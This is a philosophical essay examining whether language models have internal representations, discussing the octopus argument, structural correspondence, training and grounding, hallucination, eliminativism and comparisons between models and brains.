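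Failed tests can still be evidence, especially against a more specific claim. Suppose a test detects a representation of truth 30% of the time when a model has one, and never detects one that isn't there. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the model has such a representation should be 41% confident after one failed test and less than 3% confident after ten. But this calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If all ten tests use linear probes on short statements without negations, they will tend to miss the same representations, so ten failures are hardly stronger evidence than one.

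A failure to find one representation is also weak evidence against others. If ten good and varied tests failed to find a representation of truth, that would be a serious reason to doubt that a model has one, but no reason to doubt that the plural state is a representation. Individual failures therefore can't establish a general denial, which needs a reason that applies to every state, including those that pass the tests. A denier who accepts that models use the plural state to choose their verbs will have to rely on something that no probe or intervention measures, such as where the state's standard of correctness comes from.

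## Can a model trained on text represent the world?

The most popular reason for doubting that language models have representations is that a model trained only on text has never encountered the things the text describes. It has processed the word "coconut" many thousands of times but has never come across a coconut, so it is hard to see how anything inside it could be about coconuts. This argument doesn't depend on experiments or a theory of selection.

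### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known version of this argument in 2020. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* retells their story. Two English speakers on separate desert islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable. It is good at detecting statistical patterns and builds up a vast memory of which signals occur in which contexts. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place. Its replies seem sensible, but when the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus has nothing to connect the signal to, because it has no experience of coconuts.

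Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, and that a model trained only on text is in the same position. They were asking about understanding language, but Iwan Williams, who wrote the paper that retells the story, thinks it raises a similar difficulty for internal states. Applied to states, the argument is roughly this:

1. A text-only model takes in text, produces text and learns from text.
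2. A state can represent something only if the system has the right kind of connection to it.
3. Text alone provides no such connection to anything outside text.
4. Therefore, no state of a text-only model represents anything outside text.

Most replies reject the premise that text provides no connection to the world. But even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that language models have no representations at all. The octopus has plenty of contact with the signals and succeeds by keeping track of them. Showing that it represents nothing would require a reason why it can't represent the signals either, and the story doesn't include one.

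### Text, the world and the meaning of outputs

People who start from the lack of contact with the world arrive at three claims that are easy to confuse:

- No internal state of a language model represents anything.
- The internal states represent text, but nothing outside it.
- The sentences that a language model writes have no meaning.

To deny that language models have representations, someone must claim that none of the models' states represents anything. Someone who says that models represent only text is still a realist about representations, with a modest view of what they are about. Such a person can accept, for example, that a model has a state that represents the plural.

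The claim about outputs is separate, because a sentence can have meaning even if nothing in the machine that produced it represents anything. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is as meaningful as the original, though the photocopier represents nothing about pesticides. Conversely, a system might represent many things and still produce meaningless noises.

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the claim about outputs. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or something used in cricket, and her intention settles which. They extend this to all language. Marks and sounds could mean anything, so a speaker has to pick out particular conventions to give her words a particular meaning. They argue that language models lack the necessary intentions, so their outputs mean nothing, and readers supply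 an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. We would do the same if an ant crawling across the sand happened to leave a trail that looked like a sentence.

This conclusion is compatible with a good deal of representation. Hattangadi and Schoubye say that any implicit beliefs language models have are about statistical correlations between tokens, but a belief about tokens is still about something. Part of their case is also that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. That is true of the embedding, but later layers change the vector to suit the context. On their own account, a speaker's implicit intention consists in the way her inner representations produce her words. If a model's later layers distinguish the two kinds of bat and this difference affects what it writes next, Hattangadi and Schoubye need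 a further reason to say that the relevant states don't represent bats. Their argument about outputs then depends on the dispute about representation and can't be used to settle it.

Many philosophers think that outputs can have meaning without such intentions. Millière and Buckner describe several who build on Saul Kripke's theory of names, in which a name refers to a person through a chain of uses going back to when that person was named. Someone whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is false can still refer to him, because they learned the name from people who used it for him. A model might likewise inherit the reference of "Peano" from its training text. Kripke required the person who learns a name to intend to use it as others do, and philosophers disagree about whether a model must, or can, meet that condition. This dispute is about the model's outputs, and it could be settled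 either way without telling us whether the plural state is a representation.

### Rainbow-coloured apples

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa sound like the clearest deniers because they call language models anti-representationalist. They interpret the models using the inferentialism of the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains a sentence's meaning by its role in reasoning and the norms of the people who use it, rather than by a fact it mirrors. On this view, part of knowing what "apple" means is being ready to infer "This is a fruit" from "This is an apple". Arai and Tsugawa think that models learn such inferences from the way people write, without programmed rules of logic. Models also handle reference within language, without access to the things referred to. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", one model's attention linked "it" to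 "that" and "pig".

Arai and Tsugawa then argue that a text-only model is connected to the world only through its training data, the human feedback that adjusts it, and its conversations with users. People could change any of these at will. If somebody replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to "believe" it. They conclude that nothing guarantees that the model keeps a representational relation to the world.

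Representation doesn't require a guarantee of accuracy. If a dishonest printer moved every street on a map of Toronto, it would still be a map of Toronto, though a bad one. A child whose parents and teachers all told her that some distant fruit was rainbow-coloured would believe them, and her belief would be about that fruit. If the model came to believe that apples are rainbow-coloured, it would be wrong about apples, and only a system with representations can be wrong about something. The example shows how easily people can mislead a text-only model, which is a good reason not to trust it.

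In a stronger thought experiment, Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose text has the same statistical properties as ours. A model trained on their text would have the same weights as a model trained on ours. Hattangadi and Schoubye use this to argue that models are not sensitive to meaning. A denier could add that a state can't be about coconuts if it would be the same whatever "coconut" meant.

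However, the two bodies of text could match only by an extraordinary coincidence. What people write depends on what they are writing about, so if "coconut" meant volcanoes, people would be unlikely to write that it fell out of a tree or that they drank its milk. The thought experiment removes this dependence by holding the text fixed. It is also common for things that are exactly alike to be about different things. A photograph of one identical twin may be indistinguishable from a photograph of the other, but each shows the twin who stood in front of the camera. Similarly, the two models could have the same weights while their states represent different things, because different things shaped the text they learned from.

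Arai and Tsugawa don't seem to mean that nothing inside a model represents anything. They reject representationalism, which they define as the view that language serves to mirror the facts of the world. But they also say that the models have "hierarchical and distributed representations" that help them deal with complex language. So neither their paper nor Hattangadi and Schoubye's supports the general denial, and the two papers contradict each other on the meaning of outputs. Arai and Tsugawa turn to Brandom partly because they think a theory based on truth about the external world would make the models' sentences meaningless, which they find counterintuitive.

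### A map drawn from text

The octopus has had no contact with coconuts, but contact may not be the only way to represent them. Iwan Williams considers another way, structural correspondence, which is how a map relates to a city. An internal structure corresponds to an external one if we can pair their parts so that the relations among the internal parts preserve the pattern of relations among the external ones. The internal relations can be of a different kind from the external ones. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, certain cells are active when the rat is in certain places. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, so the strength of the connection between cells corresponds to the nearness of the places.

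Distance between activation patterns can play the same role in a language model. Write d for the distance between two patterns and D for the difference between two colours. If f pairs each pattern with a colour, a perfect correspondence would mean that, for any patterns a, b and c:

if d(a, b) < d(a, c), then D(f(a), f(b)) < D(f(a), f(c))

In 2021, Abdou and others compared the activations that colour words produced in BERT and two other models with a standard three-dimensional map of how colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, although the models had only processed text. The correspondence was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark later found directions in the activations of larger models along which historical events were roughly in date order, and others that corresponded to the locations of places.

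Structural correspondence is not enough to show that these models represent colours, dates and places, because such correspondences are everywhere. Distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Iwan Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the external ones. The frog fails this requirement because its success at catching flies doesn't depend on how well its activation patterns match the asteroids.

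Some evidence suggests that models are sensitive to relations between activation patterns. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how a model answers questions about capital cities, and found that certain layers add a vector that turns a tendency to write "Poland" into a tendency to write "Warsaw". When they added this vector while the model was processing other countries, it often worked for those too, turning "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect.

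Success is harder to establish because text itself corresponds to the world. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that reflect how the colours look. A model that tracked only these patterns would still form a map that matched the colours, just as a tracing of a map of Toronto matches the city even if the person tracing it doesn't know what it is. So we can't tell from the match with the colours alone whether the model relies on that match or only on the match with the words.

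Iwan Williams proposes testing cases where the facts differ from patterns in text. People probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to better fit the true capitals, then to better fit the more common pairings, and see which change helps the model more. If fitting the true capitals helps more, that would suggest that the model exploits a correspondence with the world.

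Chen and others came close to this in 2023, when they moved two models' activations along directions for latitude and longitude while the models processed city names. Moving the activations away from a city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. This is decent evidence that the models use something that corresponds to geography. But the researchers didn't test patterns of word use in the same way, so we can't tell which correspondence mattered. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, and it isn't obvious that these models had been trained for truth.

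### How training could settle it

Iwan Williams also imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anybody hears about it, so people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw, and nobody retrains the model. A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Whether a correspondence helps the model succeed therefore depends on its task, which Williams tries to determine from how the model was trained.

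In the first round of training, a false continuation counts as correct whenever it is the one in the text. In later rounds, people favour answers that are helpful and honest, so an answer can be rated lower because it is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière also base their reply on this difference in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and consider the most important to be the relation between a state and what it refers to. As Millière and Buckner explain their view, a state about the world needs a causal and informational link to it, and a history that has given the state the function of carrying that information. Models have this link through the people who wrote the training text. The history comes mainly from human feedback, although Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that some models could acquire such functions in limited domains without it.

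A link between a system's internal state and something else isn't enough to make the state a representation of that thing. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that if block letters spelling a word fell into a pond, someone with the right equipment might be able to read the word from the ripples, but the pond wouldn't represent the word.

The link also needs defending, since people write about coconuts when there are none nearby, and about dragons, which don't exist. Iwan Williams regards this as a serious hurdle for any account based on information. The problem seems less serious if the states are supposed to track facts about a thing rather than its presence. For example, newspaper reports of a football match depend on the score, even if reporters write them the next day in another city.

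A denier has a better objection to the part about history. Raters reward answers that they believe, so training might give a state the function of tracking what raters believe rather than what is true. We can't tell the two apart when the raters are right, but when they share a mistake, such as believing that Sydney is Australia's capital, training rewards the mistake. This limits what human feedback can do, but it doesn't support the view that models represent only text, because what raters believe about Australia isn't text either. The objection is also weaker when raters look up the facts, and weaker still when the reward depends on whether a program the model wrote runs.

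Another difficulty is that most of a model's states presumably form in the first round of training, before anyone gives feedback. Feedback could still give such a state a function by keeping it in place, if the weights behind it would have changed had it led to bad answers. The first round also doesn't clearly rule out states about the world. Iwan Williams points out that a model might predict text by first working out the real capital and then adjusting its answer, for instance when the text is supposed to be by someone bad at geography. Whether any model does this is an empirical question.

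*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of how much such grounding matters, given that Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether the models understand language. It matters a lot to the dispute about representation, because if even one state of a text-only model has the function of carrying information about Poland, the conclusion of the octopus argument is false, whether or not the model understands language.

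### What the whole model represents

A scientific model of a pendulum represents pendulums, and a city map represents a city. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what a language model, taken as a whole, represents when people use it to learn or work something out. This question is about a tool and its users, whereas the dispute about activations is about what happens inside the tool.

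Ruyant considers three views of what determines what a model represents. The first is that a model represents whatever it resembles. But a language model's parameters mix grammar with facts, anecdotes and its makers' preferences, so it doesn't neatly resemble any one thing. The second is that users decide what it represents. But then nobody could misuse a representation, and someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is plainly misusing the map. Ruyant prefers the third view, that what a model represents depends on norms of appropriate use set by makers, institutions or established practice. He argues that, by these norms, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define when they select the training data and fine-tune the model. If it completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for an English word, not for a kind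 of astronomical object. A conversation with a chatbot is then a fiction, in which the model helps us imagine how a certain kind of conversation would go.

The norms Ruyant appeals to may not support this answer for long. Companies offer chatbots as a way to find things out, and many people use them that way. Ruyant calls this misuse and accuses vendors of encouraging it, but he also says these norms depend partly on established practice, which can change.

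Even if Ruyant is right about the model as a whole, its parts may represent something else. A flight simulator represents imaginary flights, but one of its files may represent the actual runways at Heathrow. Ruyant accepts evidence that models like BERT represent the grammatical structure of the sentences they process. So he doesn't deny that language models have representations, and his view of the whole model is compatible with one of its internal states representing Venus.

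### Whose mistake is a hallucination?

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they fluently state falsehoods, for example by describing a book that nobody wrote. Hallucination is consistent with Arai and Tsugawa's anti-representationalism, as they say, but it is equally consistent with the opposite view, since a system that represents the world can represent it wrongly. People often have false beliefs, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs.

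A denier who calls a model's output false might seem to concede the realist's point. A sentence can be false only if it has a content that doesn't match the facts. Anyone who calls "The capital of Australia is Sydney" false therefore attributes to it a content and a standard of correctness, both of which misrepresentation requires.

A model's false sentence about Australia does not yet show that the model represents Australia, because the sentence may get its truth conditions from English. English speakers will read it as a claim about Australia whatever produced it, and that claim is false. Hattangadi and Schoubye allow for this by describing hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". If an ant's trail in the sand had spelled out the same sentence, we could call the sentence false in the same way, but the ant would not have been wrong about Australia.

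A chatbot can also produce a false sentence from a state that isn't mistaken, because it usually picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities that the model assigns. Suppose that, after "The capital of Australia is", the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 95% and "Sydney" 5%. About one answer in twenty will be false, even though the same activations produced the probabilities every time. To find out whether the model misrepresented the capital, researchers would have to examine those activations and judge them by a standard that isn't derived from the output.

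Arai and Tsugawa's standard of correctness fits badly with their definition of hallucination. They define hallucination as a departure from the facts of the actual world, but they also hold that a chatbot and the people who give it feedback settle between them what counts as correct for it. By that standard, an invented book that every rater approved of would not be an error. They could reply that "the facts" are what people would agree on after looking into the matter. But then the standard is no longer the feedback the model actually received, and it looks a lot more like ordinary truth.

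A model's training history gives a standard for judging its output that doesn't depend on the reader. If training rewarded the model only for likely text, a plausible description of a book that doesn't exist may be a complete success. Ruyant argues differently but reaches a similar conclusion, that we shouldn't see such confabulation as a defect. If later training penalised invented books, the same description is a failure, even if it delights the reader. If the raters never checked whether the books existed, training may have rewarded the invention.

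A denier might object that this standard still belongs to the raters, since their preferences set it. But a standard can apply even when the people who set it are absent. If a dog trained to bark at explosives barks at food instead, it has made a mistake, even if its trainers have retired. Someone who accepts this, and thinks that training is enough to give a state a function, should say the same about a model. Those who reject the role of training have to find the dog's standard elsewhere, perhaps in its needs as a living animal, and that would be a different argument from the one about text.

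### Models that take images and use tools

The octopus argument assumes a model that handles only text, but many leading models also accept images and can act through tools, for example by searching the web or running a program. The papers that build on this premise mostly acknowledge its limits. Ruyant sets images and speech aside. Arai and Tsugawa restrict their claims to purely linguistic models, and suggest that models with other inputs might fit Brandom's own version of inferentialism, which includes a role for perception.

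Photographs weaken the point about rainbow-coloured apples. How an apple looks in a photograph depends on the apple and the light, and only slightly on what people say about apples. Recolouring every photograph in the training data could still mislead a model, just as tinted glasses could mislead a child.

When a language model uses tools, its outputs can have effects in the world. Iwan Williams mentions SayCan, a 2022 system that used a language model to direct a robot. When told that someone had spilled a drink, it could break the request into steps such as finding a sponge and wiping up the spill. Whether the sponge ends up on the spill doesn't depend on what people usually write about sponges, so this task, at least, involves the world directly.

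None of this proves that the states of such models represent apples or sponges. The light switch in a refrigerator is in direct contact with the door, and few people think it represents the door. If what a state represents depends on its history, the timing of the contact matters too. Connecting a finished model to a camera and a robot arm gives its states new causes and effects, but it doesn't change what training selected them for. The case for representation is much stronger if the model learned from photographs of the things involved, or from whether its actions on them worked.

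Someone who denies that these models represent the world can no longer rely on their lack of contact with it and has to explain why this kind of contact isn't enough. The argument from lack of contact may still show that the states of purely text-based models represent nothing beyond text.

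## Can the two positions be combined, and do they spare brains?

Suppose a critic says that a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence has no representations, because nobody can change one of its internal states and get the behaviour we would expect from that state's supposed content. Researchers then edit Othello-GPT's activations to flip a disc, and the predicted moves change to fit the altered board. The critic replies that "representation" was never a clear concept, so the experiment settles nothing.

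A critic can switch from saying that networks have no representations to saying that nobody knows what a representation is, but must then withdraw the first claim. If nobody knows what a representation is, the critic didn't know either when making that claim. Similarly, if someone says there are no fribbles in the kitchen and later admits that "fribble" has no meaning, the original statement told us nothing about the kitchen.

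### Why nobody can assert both

The two positions rest on contradictory premises. Denying that language models have representations assumes that "representation" has a clear meaning, while eliminating the concept assumes that it is too unclear to use. Rewording one of the premises can't remove the conflict, because to show that models fail a condition, the critic has to choose one that representations must meet and test it on maps and squirrels. If the concept is too unclear for a realist to use, it is also too unclear for the critic to choose and test that condition.

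Unclear words often have clear negative cases. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, yet a single grain is certainly not one. Someone could coherently hold that "representation" is unclear in the same way and that language models are like the single grain. But they would then think the concept is clear enough to apply to language models, which makes them a denier and not an eliminativist. They would also need to show that the models are nowhere near the borderline. Consider the plural state, the pattern that a model produces after "The keys to the cabinet". It carries information about the subject, researchers can change the verb by changing this state, and training probably kept it because it helped. Careful people disagree about whether states like this are representations, so they are not as clear a negative case as the single grain.

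A critic can also reject two concepts of representation for different reasons. For example, someone might want engineers to stop calling every activation a representation, and also think that no model meets Ramsey's stricter requirement that a state must recognisably do the job of a representation. These views are consistent because "representation" means something different in each. But the problem with the engineers' concept is that it is nearly empty, not that it is unclear.

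### The conditional argument

A critic who is undecided about whether the concept is clear can still argue as follows:

1. Either the concept of representation is clear enough to use, or it isn't.
2. If it is, no state of a language model is a representation.
3. If it isn't, researchers should drop it.
4. Therefore, researchers should not say that language models have representations.

This is the defensible version of the fallback. It is valid and involves no contradiction, because the critic doesn't claim that models lack representations or that the concept is unclear.

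However, it saves the critic very little work. To support the second premise, the critic still has to give a necessary condition for representation and a reason to think that every state of every language model fails it. The third premise takes the unclarity for granted, but the critic still has to show that the unclarity does harm, that no definition would fix it, and that something else could replace the concept.

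It is tempting to think that two lines of attack must be stronger than one. Let *c* be the probability that the concept is clear, *p* the probability that models have no representations if it is, and *q* the probability that researchers should drop it if it isn't. The argument then supports its conclusion with probability

c × p + (1 − c) × q

which is an average of *p* and *q*. If both are 40%, the result is 40%, whatever the value of *c*. Two independent arguments for the same conclusion would do better. If each had a 40% chance of being sound, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them was. But the two conditionals deal with different possibilities, so neither can make up for a weakness in the other.

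The critic must also use "clear enough" in the same sense throughout, and that sense can't be "perfectly clear". When Harvey raised the idea that some people treat representation as needing no analysis, Machery replied that we can usually explain what concepts such as fitness, species and the chemical bond do in a theory and find ways to measure them, whether or not anyone can define them. The third premise applies only to concepts that are much less clear than these.

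Moving from denial to elimination is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a critic accepts a definition of representation and then notices that a refrigerator's light switch meets it. The critic now has a reason to think the definition was wrong, and if one careful definition after another fails this way, the critic has some evidence that the concept can't be fixed. The critic in the Othello story has no such evidence. A test isn't shown to be unclear because a model passes it, and the critic seemed to find this one clear enough while expecting the model to fail.

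### The realist's retreat

Realists can do the same thing in reverse. A realist might say that a model represents truth, then, when someone shows that the probe fails on sentences containing "not", reply that "representation" meant only that the activations carry information. This weaker claim may be true, but the realist has to give up whatever depended on the stronger one, such as the suggestion that the probe could detect when the model is lying.

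People can also go wrong by gathering evidence under a weak definition of representation and drawing a conclusion that needs a demanding one. Landau and Keren think this happened with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and others proposed in 2024. Its supporters check whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also produce similar activations in another. They found that models agree more as they get bigger and better, even when they have different designs or were trained on different kinds of data. They inferred that the models are converging because they increasingly approximate a single underlying reality.

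The meaning of "representation" changes between the measurements, where it is just an encoding in a model's activations, and the conclusion, where it is something that can get reality right. The measurements cannot justify this change, because two models can organise their inputs alike without anything determining what their states are about. The finding may also be weaker than it looked. Landau and Keren report a 2026 paper in which Gröger and others argue that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger's group controlled for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, although some agreement at a more local level remained.

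A realist can settle for the claim that models trained on similar data come to share a statistical model of that data. Landau and Keren treat this as a legitimate, more modest reading of the hypothesis, and it may well be true. But a realist who adopts it can't still cite the measurements as evidence that models have captured the structure of the world.

The same standard applies to Yetman, who asks whether language models process information using representations "of the sort implicated in biological cognition". If a light switch meets Yetman's four conditions, meeting them doesn't show that a model has the sort of representation that brains have. Yetman could instead claim only that models have representations of *some* sort. That would be fair, but it would weaken the original reason for asking, which was that language models with the right sort of representations are more likely to be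 good models of cognition, or even to be thinkers themselves.

### Elimination reaches the brain

If "representation" is too unclear to use about language models, it seems too unclear to use about brains as well. Eliminativists can hardly object, since the best evidence that the term is unclear comes from a survey of brain scientists. Consistent eliminativists accept that the term should be dropped for brains too. Favela and Machery mention the Churchlands and Daniel Dennett as philosophers associated with elimination, and cite Favela's own book, *The Ecological Brain*, as an attempt at an alternative without representations. The commenter who replied to Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa by accusing neuroscientists of a category error thinks that neuroscience needs only correlations and causes, and that talk of representation adds nothing to what these explain or predict.

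Harvey's comments suggest a way to argue that the concept is unclear only when applied to artificial networks. He thinks that AI researchers take representations for granted because computer programming depends on them. When a programmer writes a payroll program, she decides that one variable stands for hours worked and another for the hourly wage, so it is clear what they represent. Machery wondered why researchers who work on neural networks keep talking this way, since such networks are very different from ordinary programs. Nobody decided what any direction in a language model's activation space stands for. An eliminativist could say that the word was clear in programming and became unclear when researchers applied it to trained networks.

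This is an interesting argument, but it would spare payroll software and not brains, because nobody decided what our neurons stand for either.

Others would keep the concept of representation for brains but make it harder to apply. Sprevak and Fallon report that Krakauer and Ramsey have argued that researchers overstate the benefits of positing neural representations. Krakauer and Ramsey think an explanation that mentions only "causal mediators", states that carry an effect from a stimulus to a response, often explains and predicts just as much. They want a higher standard of evidence for representations, which might depend on how higher-level operations use the state. A sceptic about language models will probably like this proposal, because "causal mediator" describes the plural state well. But the term describes many states that neuroscientists call representations equally well, so the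 sceptic has to be willing to stop calling those representations too.

Eliminating the concept of representation might also hinder neuroscientists, even if they could eventually do without it. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies allow that a complete theory might describe a piece of neural tissue in purely causal terms. But they reply that scientists rely on attributions of content to find the relevant causal structures, so a philosopher who counts only the finished theory leaves out a central part of the science. Attributing content guided the search for a board in Othello-GPT in much the same way. This doesn't prove that the attributions were true, since a false idea can lead to a real discovery. But an eliminativist who wants researchers to drop the concept before the theory is finished needs to offer them another way to find those structures.

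### Denying it of models only

Someone can deny that language models have representations without denying that brains do. They may think the concept is clear and that it applies to brains but not to models. This view is mere prejudice unless brains and models differ in some way that bears on representation.

People, like the model, sometimes write "The key to the cabinets are" by mistake. Suppose neuroscientists found a pattern of activity in writers' brains that gave the same results as the model's plural state on every test. The denier wants to say that the writer's brain represented the subject as plural and that the model didn't, so the denier has to find a difference between them other than the test results.

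#### Evolution and training

If only evolution could make a state a representation, the states that language models acquire when engineers train them would not qualify. Neither would the writer's brain state for English plurals, because English is far too recent for natural selection to have produced it.

The denier can answer that evolution produced the brain's ability to learn, and that the states we learn inherit their functions from it. Engineers designed the procedure that trains a model, but it isn't clear why this difference should matter, and Landau and Keren report that Shea's theory also lets functions come from design. If an engineer built an artificial retina that learned to respond to edges, and a surgeon implanted it in a blind patient, few people would say that its states couldn't represent anything just because the learning procedure hadn't evolved.

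A better argument is that evolution produces living things with something at stake, because they die if they get enough wrong. Sprevak and Fallon describe a proposal by the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell to rethink neural representation in terms of relations between an organism and its environment that are meaningful for the organism, for instance because they are good or bad for its survival. Nothing is obviously good or bad for a language model in this way.

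Mitchell's proposal concerns neuroscience, and a denier would have to argue that such stakes are necessary for representation anywhere. That is hard to show, because a person can represent the number of moons orbiting Neptune even if getting it wrong would do them no harm. The denier can reply that only basic representations need stakes, and that a creature with those can build others from them. This seems to be the most promising way to separate brains from models, and it would make representation depend on the kind of system as a whole. But the denier would still need to explain why a state can't be mistaken unless its owner could suffer from the mistake. Without an explanation, having something at stake looks more relevant to whether a system has interests, and so can be harmed, than to whether its states are about anything.

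#### A body and senses

Brains belong to bodies that see and touch things, and *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* emphasises that language models lack this perceptual grounding. But perceptual grounding can't be what separates the writer from the model in the case of grammar, because having held a key doesn't help anyone see that "keys" is the subject of a sentence.

A body looks more relevant for states about keys themselves. Even there, *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that models can have content of their own without sensory contact or a body. A body and senses also don't guarantee representation, since much of what happens in a body is reflex.

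A body can even make representation less necessary. Yetman points out that organisms sometimes control their behaviour through a continuous loop of perception and action, without forming any internal stand-in. Someone crossing a dark room can keep a hand on the wall and needs no mental map. A text-only model asked where the door is can go back to earlier words in its input, but it can't touch the wall. If it answers correctly across many descriptions of many rooms, an internal stand-in for the layout is a more natural explanation of its success than of the person's.

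Bodies and senses may matter a lot for understanding. Somebody who has used a hammer knows things about hammers that are hard to put into words, such as how the weight pulls on the wrist. A model that lacks this knowledge might understand hammers poorly, or not at all, and still have states that represent them, just as most of us can represent a proton.

#### The kind of behaviour

Animals act in the world to get what they want, while a chatbot produces text. A denier might say that we attribute representations in order to explain goal-directed action, and that predicting words is not action of this kind.

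In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take the difference seriously, but they think it bears on action rather than representation. In their view, beliefs and desires require both internal representations and dispositions to act. They conclude that language models have the representations but leave open whether they have the dispositions, because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting its goals. How models play certain games suggests that the outputs might be stable enough, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't find this evidence decisive. If they are right, denying that a model has beliefs or desires does not help show that it lacks representations.

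Neuroscience supports keeping these questions apart. Yetman's examples of typical representations are a cognitive map, a feature detector and a parse tree, which records how the words of a sentence fit together. None of these is a belief or a goal, and people are usually unaware of them. A state that marks the subject of a sentence as plural would fit naturally into a parse tree.

Shea has recently suggested a closer link between agency and representation. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise his argument, an agent's representations must be coherent in some sense, and the agent must have a mechanism that keeps them so. Perhaps, then, we should attribute representations to an agent all together instead of one by one. The argument is about what an agent's representations must be like, and it doesn't follow that a system which isn't an agent has none. So the denier can't conclude from it that a language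 model has no representations, even though a model can contradict itself from one conversation to the next.

Some differences between brains and models concern representation but don't support denying that models have representations. In the same collection, Colin Klein argues that current models can represent complex structures, including causal ones, but in remarkably simple formats compared with ours. If so, brains and models differ in how they represent things.

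None of this rules out a stricter condition that language models fail, but such a condition is likely to exclude much of the brain too. For example, if a state must do more than pass on an effect to count as a representation, the neurons behind the stretch reflex probably don't qualify, while a rat's map of its surroundings might. A denier could accept this and still be right about language models. But the condition would then separate some brain states from others, and researchers would have to investigate which group a model's states belong to.

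### Several concepts for several purposes

*What are we talking about?* describes many uses of "representation", and pluralists see no need to pick one as the right concept. An engineer who wants to compress a model can call any encoding a representation. A neuroscientist explaining how rats navigate home needs a concept that involves a map the rat can use. An auditor looking for lies needs a concept that allows representations to be wrong.

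For a pluralist, the question of whether language models have representations is incomplete until we say which sense of "representation" we mean, just as we can't say whether a car is fast without knowing whether it is for racing or for driving to the shops. This partly answers the eliminativist, since ambiguity is easier to fix than unclarity. It also limits what the denier can conclude, because showing that models lack representations in the sense that matters for planning a route would not answer the auditor's question.

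Pluralism becomes too easy if a realist can always find some concept of representation that makes a claim true. Each concept must therefore serve some purpose better than the others do, and a result obtained with one doesn't automatically hold for another. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI's concept of representation differs fundamentally from cognitive science's in how it treats content, misrepresentation and use. If that is right, many published claims that a network represents something are true in AI's sense but aren't yet evidence about whether the network is like a brain.

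Mallory's pluralism is instead about the vehicles and formats of representation inside a language model. He proposes that some content belongs to directions in activation space and some to the distances between activation patterns. The distances can represent something because a language model's attention operation compares patterns with one another and acts on the result. An older kind of network, which compresses everything it has read so far into a single list of numbers, doesn't make such comparisons, so the same distances would go unused there. Mallory also thinks that some vehicles resemble names, in that their relations to one another mirror nothing in what they stand for. These views are compatible with a single concept of representation, but they make a general denial harder, because a critic who has dealt with directions may have overlooked distances.

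### Declining to choose

We can also avoid the choice by saying that the answer depends on one's theory, and that for many purposes we don't need to know which theory is right. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* takes this approach to a related question about language models' outputs rather than their internal states, which is whether the models really take part in language.

When a chatbot writes "The capital of France is Paris", people use the sentence to plan trips and infer from it that Paris is in France. If someone objects to an answer, the chatbot can revise it. Leighton thinks that most parties to the dispute accept these facts and disagree about what else speaking requires. Followers of the philosopher Paul Grice, for example, hold that a speaker must intend the audience to believe something, partly by recognising that intention. Leighton objects that this would exclude a two-year-old who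 points at a cookie and says "want", and that making such a requirement part of the definition of language excludes chatbots "by definitional fiat". Leighton would start from what everyone accepts and add a further requirement only if some purpose calls for it.

This follows Arthur Fine's view of the debate about scientific realism. Physicists who think electrons really exist and physicists who think they are a useful posit rely on the same laboratory results. Fine recommended accepting those results without adding either philosophy.

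Leighton also borrows a distinction from Huw Price. A sentence is an *i-representation* if it has a place in a network of inferences. For example, "The cat is on the mat" rules out "The cat is outside". Something is an *e-representation* if it tracks the environment, as a fuel gauge does. Leighton concludes that the outputs of language models are i-representations, and that whether they are also about the world depends on the theory one applies to them.

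The method carries over to internal states fairly well. Realists and deniers already agree about what the probes and interventions found, so we can ask what each further condition is for. Someone who only wants to steer a model towards the right verb doesn't need any further condition. But the content of Leighton's view doesn't carry over so easily. On this view, sentences are connected to the world by people who can challenge them, ask for reasons and withdraw them when they turn out to be wrong. Anybody can check the timetable when someone says that the train leaves at three, but nobody can challenge an activation pattern in this way. The later layers of Othello-GPT do correct earlier errors about who owns a square, but this is a poor substitute for people publicly giving and asking for reasons.

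A denier can also question whether it is neutral to start from Leighton's claim that language models already qualify as participants in linguistic practice. A Gricean might say that starting there takes the side of those who explain meaning by use. The charge of definitional fiat is fair when someone chooses a condition in order to keep machines out, but not when the condition has independent support. For example, the difference between maps and tree rings supports the requirement that a representation be able to be wrong.

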